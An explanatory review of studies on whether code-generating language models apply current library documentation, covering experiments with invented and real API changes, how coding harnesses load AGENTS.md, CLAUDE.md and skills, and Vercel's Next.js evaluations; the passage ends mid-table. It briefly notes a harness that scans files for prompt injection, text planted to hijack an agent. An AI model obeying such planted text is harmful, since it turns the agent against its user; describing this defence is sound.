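A language model turns each token in its context into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors through a series of layers. The largest model that Bae and colleagues tested has 32 layers. Each layer has two main parts that can add information to a vector.

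Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current position with earlier ones, assigns each a weight, and adds the weighted mixture of their information to the current vector. This way, a head can bring the name `numpy` from a migration notice to the place where the model is about to write a function call.

The feed-forward part processes each position separately and supplies much of what the model learned in training. If the training data often paired histograms with `scipy`, it can add information that favours `scipy`.

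After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to compute a score for every possible next token. Since each part adds to the same vector, the score is roughly a sum:

score(token) ≈ starting value + attention contributions + feed-forward contributions

The model then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^score(token) ÷ sum of e^score over all tokens

The roles are less clearly divided than this suggests. Jeripity Venkata cites 2024 work by Jin and colleagues, which found that some attention heads mainly carry information from the context and others mainly retrieve stored knowledge. Disabling some of these heads changed how models responded to conflicts between the two. Jeripity Venkata also describes two kinds of failure from the ReDeEP study. Heads that copy from the context can lose the information while the model generates its answer, or feed-forward layers can add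 so much stored knowledge that it overrides the context.

An example with invented scores shows how this could work for the histogram function. In the example, the next token must be either `numpy` or `scipy`, and three influences add to the two tokens' scores.

| Influence | Added to `numpy` | Added to `scipy` | Probability of `numpy` so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | 3.0 | 5.0 | 12% |
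| Migration notice | 3.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Old calls in open files | 0.0 | 1.5 | 27% |

With stored knowledge alone, `scipy` scores 2 points higher than `numpy`, so the probability of `numpy` is 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 12 per cent. The notice raises the total for `numpy` to 6.0. It also adds a little to `scipy`, because such notices usually name the removed function and an attention head may copy the wrong name. The old calls then raise `scipy` to 7.0, and the model is again more likely to write the outdated version, even though the notice is still in the context.

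A small change in the scores can change the output a lot. Without the old calls, `numpy` leads by half a point. If the notice added 2.4 to `numpy` instead of 3.0, `scipy` would lead by a tenth of a point, and a model that always takes the highest-scoring token would write the old call every time. This may be one reason modest changes in wording can reverse an answer.

In a real model the contributions are not independent, because the feed-forward layers process vectors that attention has already changed. The notice can therefore affect which stored knowledge the model retrieves. The amount of attention on a word also doesn't reliably show its influence. Bae and colleagues found that attention patterns in Llama 3 models often didn't match the source the models had used for their answers. Methods such as context-aware decoding are designed to directly strengthen the context's influence on the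 scores.

### Invented deprecations in Python

Bae and colleagues tested knowledge conflicts in code on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model first solved short Python problems from two standard collections. The researchers then picked a function or operator from the model's solution, added a false statement about it to the prompt and ran the model again. The false statement was that Python had removed the function, replaced it with an identical one whose name began with `new_`, or removed the operator. Some prompts presented the change as part of the latest version of Python, and others as part of an imaginary language otherwise like Python.

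The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the statement, with results for factual questions below. For removals, a response followed the statement if it no longer contained the function or operator. For replacements, it had to contain the new function and not the old one.

| False statement | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 5.1 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| Function replaced | 1.9 | 9.4 | 25.7 |
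| Operator removed | 5.3 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Different capital city | 47.7 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Different Olympic winner | 100 | 95.2 | 76.7 |

In code, the models mostly kept the original function or operator. Larger models followed the statement more often in code but less often on factual questions. Bae and colleagues suggest that larger models store more facts, which would explain the decrease on factual questions. It would also explain why the models kept their answers about capitals, which are common knowledge, more often than their answers about Olympic winners.

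Code probably shows the opposite pattern because following the statement takes more skill. A model can copy the name of a city from the context, but it may have to solve a problem in a different way to avoid a familiar function. The 8B model also followed some replacement statements only partly, using both the old function and the new one in 13.8 per cent of its responses to them.

Bae and colleagues conclude that naming a replacement may make models less successful than only announcing a removal, because a smaller share of the responses that followed the statement were correct. This conclusion holds for the two smaller models. For the 8B model, 14.1 per cent of all responses both followed the statement and worked, whether or not it named a replacement. Naming the replacement made this model follow the statement more often, but the additional responses contained errors.

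The low rates are weak evidence that models disregard real documentation, because the models were small and the claims were implausible. Python's developers are very unlikely to remove a basic operator, as Bae and colleagues acknowledge, and a function called `new_sorted` doesn't exist. A programmer might also ignore such a statement if it had no source, and code that followed it could fail in real Python. A notice about a real library change is much more believable, and the experiment doesn't show how the models would have treated one.

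The scoring could also have counted a response as following the statement when the model just happened to solve the problem without the function on its second attempt. This matters most for the 1B model, where only about one response in twenty counted as following a removal.

Bae and colleagues then looked for signs of the conflict inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vector at one layer, to predict whether the response would come from parametric knowledge or the context. Probes trained and tested on code reached 100 per cent accuracy in many layers. However, the paper lists the code data as 234 conflicting statements and 234 true ones. This even split doesn't match the responses, which were mostly parametric. The probes may therefore have learned to distinguish the two kinds of statement, which is easier than predicting the source of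 the answer.

To test whether models represent conflict in a general way, the researchers trained probes on factual questions and tested them on code. The best result, 80.65 per cent, came from one layer of the 8B model. The layers on either side reached 63 and 73 per cent, while most layers in all three models stayed near chance, 50 per cent. One layer of the 3B model scored only 28 per cent. Because the best score is the highest of 76 layers across the three models, it overstates how well such probes work. The results suggest at most that the 8B model represents conflicts in facts and in code in partly the same way.

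Finally, the researchers tried steering, which means changing the internal vectors while the model runs. They calculated the average difference between the vectors for conflicting and ordinary prompts, kept the part along the probe's direction, and added or subtracted it to push the model towards one source. When they applied probes trained on factual questions to code, they changed the 8B model's response as intended in 12.6 per cent of cases. In the abstract they call this an improvement of up to 12.6 per cent over a random baseline, but in the results they give it as the success rate itself. Steering towards the context, as a developer with new documentation would want, succeeded in 9.2 per cent of cases. Steering also requires access to the model's internal vectors, which developers who use a commercial model through an online service usually don't have.

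## Putting the current API documentation in the prompt

Ashik and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model uses current documentation in its prompt. They used real library changes, so the text in the prompt was true, whereas many experiments on knowledge conflicts used false statements, which a model may be right to reject. They also compared a short notice about each change with the same notice plus full documentation.

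### Real updates and older models

The researchers used release notes from eight Python libraries for data analysis, scientific computing and machine learning, limited to versions released after December 2023. GPT-5 mini extracted the API changes, and two of the researchers checked its work by hand. The final set has 270 updates: 45 deprecations, 128 modifications and 97 additions. SciPy accounts for 118 of the updates.

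For each update, the researchers prepared a short notice describing the change, like the one about `scipy.histogram`, and documentation from the library's official pages. The documentation contains the function's signature (its name and parameters), descriptions of the parameters and return value, usage examples and other notes. For a deprecated function, they supplied the documentation of its replacement, such as `numpy.histogram` for `scipy.histogram`.

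They chose eleven models with training cutoffs before December 2023. GPT-4o mini was the only commercial one. The other ten were open models with 1.3 billion to 34 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen families. Only the R1 models reason in text before they answer.

Each model wrote a short program for every update with each of four prompts:

- the notice alone
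- the notice and the documentation
- the notice and the documentation, with an instruction to reason first
- all of this, with a further instruction to check the finished code

The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the prompts were direct requests for an example of the new, changed or replacement API. In ordinary work, a developer who wants a bar chart of measurements doesn't name the function, so the model has to recognize that the documentation applies.

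### How often the models adopted the update and produced working code

The researchers measured success in two stages:

adoption rate = programs that partly or fully adopt the update ÷ all programs

executable rate = adopting programs that run ÷ programs that partly or fully adopt the update

A program counts as adopting the update if it calls `numpy.histogram`, even with the wrong arguments, but not if it still calls `scipy.histogram`. GPT-5 mini judged every answer by this criterion. The researchers then ran the programs that adopted the update with the library version that introduced the change.

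With the notice alone, the average adoption rate was 74.64 and the average executable rate 42.55 per cent. Adding the documentation raised them to 92.87 and 66.36 per cent. Adoption rose most for deprecated APIs, from 59 to 95 per cent. CodeLlama-13B, for example, used the replacement in 7 of 45 programs with the notice alone and in 40 with the documentation added.

A gain that large is surprising, since the sample notice already names `numpy.histogram`. The documentation repeats the new name and shows it in working code, which may give it more influence than a sentence or two. Xie and colleagues similarly found that, on factual questions, ChatGPT followed a full passage far more often than a bare statement. Ashik and colleagues didn't vary length or repetition separately, so it's unclear which part of the documentation caused the gain.

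An executable rate of 66.36 per cent doesn't mean that two thirds of all answers worked, because it leaves out the answers that ignored the update. The share of all answers that adopted the update and ran is

overall success = adoption rate × executable rate

With the notice alone, GPT-4o mini adopted 236 of the 270 updates, and 153 of those programs ran:

(236 ÷ 270) × (153 ÷ 236) = 153 ÷ 270 = 56.7 per cent

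With documentation, 195 of its programs ran, or 72.2 per cent. With reasoning and self-checking as well, 215 ran, or 79.6 per cent.

The same calculation for all eleven models, using the published counts, gives these percentages:

| Updates | Notice | Notice and documentation | With reasoning | With reasoning and self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated | 30.7 | 73.1 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| Modified | 35.4 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 59.4 |
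| Added | 32.8 | 61.0 | 62.9 | 72.5 |
| All | 33.7 | 57.6 | 60.1 | 67.1 |

The overall result with documentation is 57.6 per cent, lower than the figure of about 62 per cent obtained by multiplying the published averages. Those averages give the three types of update equal weight, but modifications make up almost half of the set and have the lowest success rate.

The counts also avoid a problem with the executable rates. For the smallest R1 model, the adoption results imply that 88 programs adopted a modification in the last setting, but the researchers calculated its executable rate from only 76. A rate calculated from all the updates doesn't depend on which number is right.

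Larger models generally adopted updates more often, but their code didn't always run more reliably. With documentation, overall success for the three DeepSeek-Coder models rose with size, from 61.9 to 68.1 to 69.3 per cent. CodeLlama's was 61.9 per cent at 7 billion parameters, 41.5 at 13 billion and 60.4 at 34 billion. The researchers compressed the largest open models to fit their hardware, which may have reduced those models' accuracy.

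### Why modified APIs are hardest

With the notice alone, the models did slightly better on modifications than on the other updates. Adding the documentation raised success by only 14 points for modifications, compared with 42 for deprecations and 28 for additions.

A modified function usually keeps its name, and the change may affect a single parameter. The models often called the right function but ignored the change to its parameters. This error accounted for 43.4 per cent of the modifications that they failed to adopt even with reasoning and self-checking.

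For example, a model that starts to write a call to one of the SciPy solvers has seen many examples that use the old tolerance argument instead of `rtol`. By contrast, `numpy.histogram` is an old function with well-known arguments, so once a model has switched to it, training helps the model complete the call.

For two models, documentation reduced the number of working programs for modified APIs. GPT-4o mini's count fell from 94 to 87, although it adopted three more of the updates. CodeLlama-13B's fell from 44 to 17. The published counts reflect one program per update in each setting, so a difference of seven could be chance, but the CodeLlama drop is too large for that. Ashik and colleagues don't explain either result. Full documentation may lead a model to use more optional parameters, giving it more chances to make a mistake. With reasoning and self-checking, the two counts rose to 96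 and 77.

### What went wrong in the failed programs

Two failures by GPT-4o mini show the difference between ignoring an update and applying it badly.

NumPy 2.0.0 added `numpy.unique_values`, which returns the distinct values in an array. When Ashik and colleagues asked for an example, the model wrote `unique_values = np.unique(array)`. It called the much older function `numpy.unique` and used the new function's name for a variable. They suggest that the model reverts to an old API when a new one closely resembles it.

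The program still works for a developer who only wants the distinct values, because `numpy.unique` also returns them. It counts as a failure because the task was to demonstrate the new function. The researchers report that this failure occurred even with reasoning and self-checking, but they also list 100 per cent adoption for GPT-4o mini on added APIs in that setting. Either the example comes from another setting or the judge mistakenly counted it as adoption.

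The other failure involved `scipy.integrate.cubature`, a SciPy function that estimates integrals. GPT-4o mini chose the right function and valid parameter names, but it set `rule='genz-malek'`, which SciPy doesn't recognise. The researchers describe this value as invented, but it looks more like a misspelling of `genz-malik`, a rule SciPy does have. Outdated knowledge of the function can't explain the error, because SciPy's developers added `cubature` after the model's training cutoff.

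GPT-5 mini also classified the causes of the failures that remained with reasoning and self-checking. Of the 2,970 answers in that setting, 195 didn't adopt the update, and 781 adopted it but didn't run. The table lists the main causes.

| Stage | Cause | Share of failures at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Not adopted | Ignored the update | 42.1% |
| Not adopted | Used only the old API | 16.4% |
| Not adopted | Mixed the old and new APIs | 12.3% |
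| Adopted but didn't run | Error unrelated to the update | 47.9% |
| Adopted but didn't run | Wrong parameters | 26.6% |
| Adopted but didn't run | Wrong assumption about the API's behaviour | 16.0% |

In much of the remaining non-adoption, the models invented an API. This was especially common for additions. When the models failed to use a newly added function, they made one up 63 per cent of the time, but that is only about 12 answers because they rarely failed to adopt an addition.

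The mixed-usage category conflicts with the definition of adoption. A program that uses both the old and the new API makes some use of the new one, so it should have passed the adoption test. There were about 24 of these cases, so moving them would change the totals very little.

### Asking the model to reason and check its work

The reasoning instruction used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through the problem in text before answering. Here the model had to analyse the notice and the documentation before writing code. On its own, this instruction raised overall success only slightly, from 57.6 to 60.1 per cent.

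The instruction to check the code, which the researchers call self-reflection, helped more. For a deprecated API, the model had to confirm that:

- the old function didn't appear
- the replacement had all its required parameters
- the code used no unsupported or invented arguments
- the code was valid Python and would run

If any check failed, the model had to write the code again. Together, the two instructions raised the average adoption rate by only about two percentage points, since documentation had already brought it above 90 per cent. They raised the average executable rate by about 7.5 percentage points, from 66.36 to about 73.9 per cent. Ashik and colleagues report the relative increase, 11.33 per cent.

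Most of the benefit from reasoning and self-checking came from a few models. For added APIs, they produced 123 more working programs across the eleven models, 101 of them from the four R1 models. For modified APIs, they produced 137 more, 60 of them from CodeLlama-13B, which had done poorly with documentation alone. Overall success for the other six models rose by about 5 points, though one of them, the smallest DeepSeek-Coder model, did slightly worse.

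It is also unclear how much checking the models did. They never ran the code, unlike the models that received test feedback in GitChameleon 2.0. They were instructed to output only the final version, so some may not have written a draft to review. The checklist may have helped simply by repeating the main requirements at the end of the prompt. Sun and colleagues found in their work on factual conflicts that repeating a passage increased its influence.

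### How much of the failure comes from outdated knowledge

Ashik and colleagues' failure analysis supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that models "still struggle to override stale parametric knowledge" when they have the documentation. Of the programs that adopted an API update but didn't run, almost half failed for reasons unrelated to the update, mostly syntax errors and other mistakes in the surrounding code. The models might have made the same mistakes with a library that had never changed.

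In the last setting, the model used only the old API in about 32 of 2,970 answers, or 1 per cent. The total rises to about 12 per cent when it includes every answer that ignored the update, mixed old and new usage or had wrong parameters. Some of those errors had causes other than outdated knowledge, although a few of the wrong assumptions about an API's behaviour may also reflect it. The researchers didn't publish the same breakdown for the notice alone, where outdated knowledge may have had a larger effect.

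The experiment also lacks the no-context baseline that Bae and colleagues used. Ashik and colleagues included the notice in every prompt, so they can't show which updates contradicted what a particular model would have written without it. The 97 additions had no old version for the model to use instead, except where it substituted a similar function.

Some of the deprecations were also already familiar to the models. The researchers report that 27 of the 45 deprecated APIs predate December 2023, and they attribute the high scores partly to the models' familiarity with many of the replacements. In the case of the histogram notice, SciPy's developers had recommended `numpy.histogram` since 2019, so a model trained in 2023 could have learned about both the function and the advice to use it. High adoption in such cases may partly reflect what the model already knew.

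GPT-5 mini judged whether each program adopted the update, and its labels matched the researchers' in 91.4 per cent of a sample of 1,000 programs. That is accurate enough to confirm a rise of 18 points. But its 8.6 per cent error rate is larger than the 7.1 per cent of answers that failed to adopt the update when the prompt included documentation, so small differences between high adoption rates are unreliable. The failure categories are less certain than the adoption rates, because the researchers checked only 50 of those labels and agreed with 45.

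Running a program is also a weak test of correctness. The researchers treat successful execution as a sign that the model has fully adopted the update, but a program that overlooked the solvers' new default for `atol` would still run. The rate of correct use may therefore be lower than the executable rate.

Work on private libraries suggests that models have difficulty applying documentation even when they have little old knowledge to override. Outsiders can't see these libraries, so models can't have learned them in training. *Learning from Execution* (2026) reports that even when given exactly the right API documentation, every model solved fewer than 60 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark. The models sometimes called a single function incorrectly, passed the wrong result from one function to another, or failed to combine the functions into a solution.

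*To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes similar failures. The researchers chose models that were unlikely to have seen the relevant library versions in training and gave them the documentation for every required API. In many failures, the model left out a necessary call or misread a function's signature. These tasks often require several unfamiliar functions at once, so they are harder than writing one example for one update. Still, the failures show that a low success rate with documentation doesn't by itself prove that outdated knowledge overrode the documentation.

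### Signatures, examples and descriptions

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the kinds of information that Ashik and colleagues had supplied together. They compared older and newer releases of 21 Python libraries to find functions that were new or had changed signatures. They wrote tasks in which a model had to fill a gap in a working program, and checked whether each answer called the target API in the same way as a reference solution.

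This design avoids two weaknesses of the earlier experiment. For each model, the researchers kept only tasks that it had failed three times without documentation, as evidence that it lacked the necessary knowledge. They also discarded tasks that a stronger model couldn't solve with full documentation, which removed many that were faulty or too hard for other reasons.

The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which attempted 1,670 tasks. Its success depended heavily on what the prompt contained:

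| Information about the API | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Description of how it works | 3.2% |
| Name and signature | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

Providing only examples worked almost as well as providing everything together. An example shows which function to call and how to call it, while a signature leaves the model to work out suitable argument values. The five other models, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, also did much better with examples than with signatures.

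Signatures helped more with existing functions that had changed than with new ones. Adding the signature to the examples raised success from 61.2 to 71.4 per cent for changed functions, but only from 68.5 to 69.1 per cent for new ones. An example may not use the parameter that changed, but the signature shows it. For the SciPy solvers, a useful note would therefore include a short example that uses `rtol`, along with the complete new signature, which also gives the default for `atol`.

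With the signature and examples together, changed functions were no harder than new ones. Ashik and colleagues also provided both, but in their results models still did much worse on changed functions than on new ones. The two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues filtered theirs by difficulty and counted only changes to signatures.

The advantage of examples may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers also used them when building the tasks. When they substituted new examples, scores fell but the main pattern remained.

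More documentation isn't always better. Liu and colleagues also had a search system choose five passages from the documentation of many APIs, and success fell from 71.4 to 51.0 per cent. Much of the drop came from searches that missed the target API, but in 960 tasks where the search found it, the score was 6.4 points lower than when the prompt contained only that API's documentation. The search may have returned only part of what the model needed, or the other passages may have distracted it.

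### Evidence from 2026 models

None of these studies repeats the comparison between a notice and full documentation on a leading 2026 model and then runs the code. The closest test, from Google, measures only adoption. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a skill for the Gemini API, through which programs use Google's Gemini models. It lists the current models and software development kits (SDKs, the libraries that connect a program to the service), gives sample code, and links to the official documentation.

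The developers gave Gemini models 117 programming prompts with and without the Gemini API Agent Skill. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old SDKs. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28.2 per cent of the prompts without the skill and 96.6 per cent with it.

This is stronger evidence of an override than the high adoption rates for the older models, because the baseline shows that the new text had an old habit to overcome. Without the skill, Gemini 3.1 Pro used an old SDK in most answers. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash scored even lower without it, at 6.8 per cent, and also improved greatly with it. The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less. Schmid and McDonald attribute the difference to the newer models' stronger reasoning, although they didn't test this separately.

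The score is weak evidence that the code was correct, because a program could use the new SDK badly and still pass. The model also had to open the skill and could download further documentation, so the score depended on both finding the information and following it. Google was also evaluating its own product. Schmid and McDonald note that Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, found that direct instructions in AGENTS.md can be more effective than a skill.

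Google's announcement *Improve coding agents’ performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills* reports that agents with both the skill and a live documentation server had a 96.3 per cent pass rate and used 63 per cent fewer tokens per correct answer than with ordinary prompts. The announcement doesn't define a pass, so it adds little evidence about whether the programs worked.

Newer models still need the information, since even GPT-5.5 did worse on evolving APIs in the tests by Cipollone and colleagues. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 tasks that required recently changed functions from popular Rust packages. They gave the models the project's files and tests but no documentation of the changes. Rust's compiler checks a program's types and function calls before the program can run, and it rejected 51.7 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's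 attempts, 65.0 per cent of GPT-5.3 Codex's and 90.0 per cent of those by a small Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

Changed APIs can't account for all of these failures, because Rust is difficult for models in general. When the researchers asked Opus 4.8 to translate difficult C programs into Rust, a task that didn't depend on library updates, its code failed to compile at almost the same rate, in 51.8 per cent of attempts. However, in the tasks with changed APIs, 18.1 per cent of the errors the compiler caught while models were writing were calls with the wrong number of arguments. The researchers link these errors to changes in the packages' APIs, which suggests that newer models still struggle with parameters when they have no documentation.

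## What a fresh session loads, fetches and loses

In most of the experiments above, researchers put the documentation in the prompt. In ordinary use, the harness and the agent determine what reaches the model. Suppose a developer saves a note about the histogram change in a project, then opens a new session and asks for a bar chart of measurements. Whether the model receives the note depends on which file contains it, which harness is running and what the agent opens.

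### What the harness inserts before the task

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) recorded what five coding agents send to their models at the start of a session. They ran 1,886 releases of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode, each in an empty folder with the same short prompt, and intercepted the first request.

Nearly all of each request came from the harness. The request from the latest Claude Code release in the study, dated August 2026, had 74,078 characters. The definitions of 20 tools made up 77 per cent of it, and the system prompt, which holds the harness's main instructions, made up another 13 per cent. The user's prompt made up 0.03 per cent. Across the five agents, the latest requests ranged from 29,387 characters for OpenCode to 124,873 for Qwen Code.

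The researchers sorted the instructions by purpose, such as how to write to the user, how to use tools and when to ask permission. None of their categories covers library documentation, so facts about SciPy have to come from the project, the user or the agent's own searches.

This inserted text can change a lot between releases. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with one search tool, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Version 2.1.70 restored the definitions a day later. Two experiments that run the same model in different versions of Claude Code may therefore give it quite different input.

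In a real project, Claude Code loads the instruction file, saved notes, the names of connected tools and the descriptions of available skills, according to Anthropic. A histogram note in CLAUDE.md reaches the model in full, but if the note is inside a skill, the model starts with only the skill's name and description.

### Which project files the harness finds

Harnesses look for different file names. The table summarises what Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code of six harnesses, with the Claude Code information updated from Anthropic's documentation.

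| Harness | Loaded at the start | Files in subfolders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md in its place | When the agent works with a file there |
| Codex | AGENTS.md in each folder from the project root to the working directory | At the start, if they lie on that path |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | Attached to tool results |
| Mistral Vibe | AGENTS.md | When the agent reads a file there |
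| OpenCode | The first it finds of AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and CONTEXT.md | When the agent reads a file there |
| Hermes | The first it finds of its own file, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules | Attached to tool results |

A project can therefore contain a correct note that never reaches the model. Claude Code began to fall back on AGENTS.md only with version 2.1.277, on 18 September 2026, according to *Claude Code Memory*, a page on a personal site. Before then, a developer who put the histogram note only in AGENTS.md would have needed to add a CLAUDE.md that pointed to it. A project with both files still needs that pointer, because Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when there is no CLAUDE.md.

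Hermes also scans each file it finds for signs of prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an agent, and blocks the whole file if anything matches. This could block a harmless note that contains a suspicious phrase.

An agent can also miss a file in a subfolder. If the histogram note is in `analysis/CLAUDE.md` and the agent writes its chart in a new `reports` folder without opening anything in `analysis`, the note never loads.

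The evidence for these failures is source code and product documentation. No study here measures how often projects lose instructions this way. The harm is easier to estimate, because a file the harness doesn't read has the same effect as no file, and several experiments below compare agents with and without the file.

### What the agent has to open

An agent chooses a skill by its name and description, so improving the instructions inside can't affect whether the agent opens it, as Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Roulette*. They cite a survey in which 26.4 per cent of skills sampled from public GitHub repositories had no description of when to use them, which leaves the agent little to judge by.

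The more skills a task needs, the less likely an agent is to open all of them. If it opens each relevant skill 60 per cent of the time and the decisions are independent, it opens all four skills for a task only 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). Lee and colleagues have planned 20,400 trials to measure how often agents actually open relevant skills and what changes that rate.

*MedSkill-E$^{2}$* (2026) measured how often agents opened a relevant skill in medical tasks rather than library work. Claude Code opened it in 12 per cent of runs and Codex in 65 per cent. With what the researchers call operational support, the rates rose to 97 and almost 100 per cent, and the agents completed many more tasks. Nearly all of Claude Code's 785 additional successes came from tasks where it had not opened the skill without the support. Only 27 came from tasks where it had opened the skill both with and without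 it. For Codex, 182 of 433 additional successes came from tasks where it had opened the skill both times. Prompting the agents to use the skill, without the rest of the support, produced a gain only 19 per cent as large.

Whether an agent opens a skill depends on the model as well as the harness. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports on agents that had 83 skills available while they checked financial programs for security flaws. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none. DeepSeek's rate stayed near zero in other harnesses too. The researchers attribute the difference to model capability, but comparing two models can't rule out other differences in training.

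Agents could open library documentation even less often, because the need for guidance is less obvious in a request for a bar chart than in a medical question.

### Vercel's Next.js 16 evaluation

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026) is the fullest comparison of skills and always-loaded files for changed APIs. Vercel was testing documentation for its own product. The tasks focused on Next.js 16 features missing from the models' training data, including `forbidden()`, a new function, and `cookies()`, an existing one that had become asynchronous, so a program has to wait for its result.

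Vercel tested an agent with no documentation, with a documentation skill, with the same skill plus an instruction to use it, and with a documentation index in AGENTS.md. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the code built, passed an automatic check for common errors (linting), passed tests of its behaviour, and passed overall.

| Configuration | Build | Lint | Tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
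| No documentation | 84 | 95 | 63 | 53 |
| Skill | 84 | 89 | 58 | 53 |
| Skill and an instruction to use it | 95 | 100 | 84 | 79 |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The agent never opened the skill in 56 per cent of cases, which explains much, but not all, of why the skill didn't help. The agent opened it in the other 44 per cent, and the overall score still didn't rise. Perhaps those were mostly tasks that the agent would have passed anyway.

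Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks or name the model. The rounded percentages in the table all suggest a suite of 19 tasks, since 10 of 19 is 53 per cent, 15 is 79 and 18 is 95. The 56 per cent figure doesn't fit 19, so Vercel may have counted repeated runs or used an earlier version of the suite, from before it removed ambiguous prompts and flawed tests.

If there were 19 tasks, the perfect score is less certain than it looks. The lowest true success rate p that is compatible with 19 passes out of 19, at the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, satisfies

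p¹⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.82

Lee and colleagues set a stricter standard for skills, requiring an agent to open the right skill in 60 out of 60 trials so that the lower bound on its success rate is above 95 per cent. The same one-sided calculation would give a lower bound of 85 per cent for 19 out of 19. Vercel also used retries to reduce random variation. If it counted a task as passed when any attempt succeeded, the true rate for a single attempt would be lower still.

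On the same assumption, the index beat having no documentation on nine tasks and lost on none. If the documentation made no difference, a result that one-sided would occur about once in 256 tries. The index beat the skill with instructions on four tasks and lost on none, which would occur by chance one time in eight. The evaluation is good evidence that the documentation helped, but weaker evidence that an index works better than a skill the agent has been told to open. The skill's apparent harm in the test column, which Vercel suggests may come from distraction, would amount to a difference of one task.

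### The index, and the effect of wording

Vercel's 8 KB block in AGENTS.md was only an index, although the article's title suggests that the agent had the documentation itself in its context from the start. Each line gave a folder and the names of the documentation files in it, separated by vertical bars to save space. The files were in a folder called `.next-docs`, in the version that matched the project, and the agent had to open the ones it needed. Vercel compressed the block from about 40 KB and reports the same perfect score afterward.

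Above the list, Vercel told the agent to "prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning" for all Next.js work, meaning it should look things up before relying on what it learned in training.

Vercel explains the result by saying that an always-loaded file removes the decision to look something up. That is only partly true, because the agent still had to decide to open a page. But the list was a permanent reminder that the pages existed, and file names for specific topics are a better prompt than one general skill description. Vercel added the list and the instruction together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

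It also didn't report how often the agent opened the pages. An agent could load an index and then write code from memory, and none of the studies here measures how often that happens. The nearest evidence is from LibEvoBench, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used a search tool available to it.

The wording of the instruction also affected how well the agent used the skill. When told "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and followed its patterns too closely, without learning enough about the project. In one task it wrote a correct page using the `'use cache'` directive but left out the setting that the directive needs in the project's configuration file. When told to explore the project first and then use the skill, it got both right. Vercel gives only this one example and no separate scores for the two wordings, so the advantage of exploring first is plausible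 but not well established.

### What Next.js shipped, and later results

Vercel's developers then built the documentation into the framework. According to the 16.2 announcement by Next.js (2026), the installed package now contains the full documentation as text files, which are upgraded with the package so that they match the code. New projects start with an AGENTS.md file that contains an instruction for agents to read the relevant page before writing any code, and the line "Your training data is outdated — the docs are the source of truth." A one-line CLAUDE.md loads AGENTS.md so that Claude Code finds it.

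Version 16.3 extended this to existing projects. When a developer starts the local server with `next dev` and the program detects a coding agent, it writes the instruction into AGENTS.md. The text now begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know". According to Next.js, the same release retired the earlier skills that taught facts about the framework and kept skills for multi-step jobs, such as moving an application to a new caching system.

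Unlike the 8 KB index that Vercel tested in January, these instructions give the location of the documentation but don't list its pages. The current Next.js guide still cites the 100 per cent result for the bundled documentation, although that score came from the index. The instructions can also point to a folder that the agent doesn't see, because in a monorepo (a repository that holds several projects) the package may not be visible from the top folder. They now include a warning about this.

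A later test probably reflects the shipped version better. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* tested 12 combinations of model and agent on 21 tasks on 17 March 2026, the day before the release of 16.2. Each combination attempted the tasks with and without an AGENTS.md file that provided the bundled documentation. All 12 did better with the file, and their average score rose from 64 to 88 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 67 to 100 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 from 71 to 100 and GPT-5.4 from 86 to 95. The weakest, Kimi K2.5, went from 19 to 52 per cent, so access to the right pages doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The published scores don't show whether Kimi failed to open the pages or misapplied them.

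Newer models may have less room to improve on such tasks. In Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which cover another web framework, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon completed all the tasks. The results have no column for runs without documentation, so they can't show whether these models still depend on it.

### Always-loaded files on ordinary repository tasks

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no such benefit in ordinary repository work. The tasks came from 17 changes that maintainers had accepted into three Python projects: a package manager, a library for Google's Firebase service and a compiler. Each agent received a description of the change and the code from before it was made. The agent passed if its solution satisfied the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see.

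Khatri compared three conditions. In the first, the agent had no AGENTS.md file. In the second, the harness inserted the project's whole AGENTS.md (248 to 1,236 words). In the third, the selective condition, the agent had a folder of topic files and a hint to consult them. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex ran GPT-5.5, with three attempts at each task in each condition. The table gives the share of attempts that passed.

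| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 58.8% (30 of 51) |
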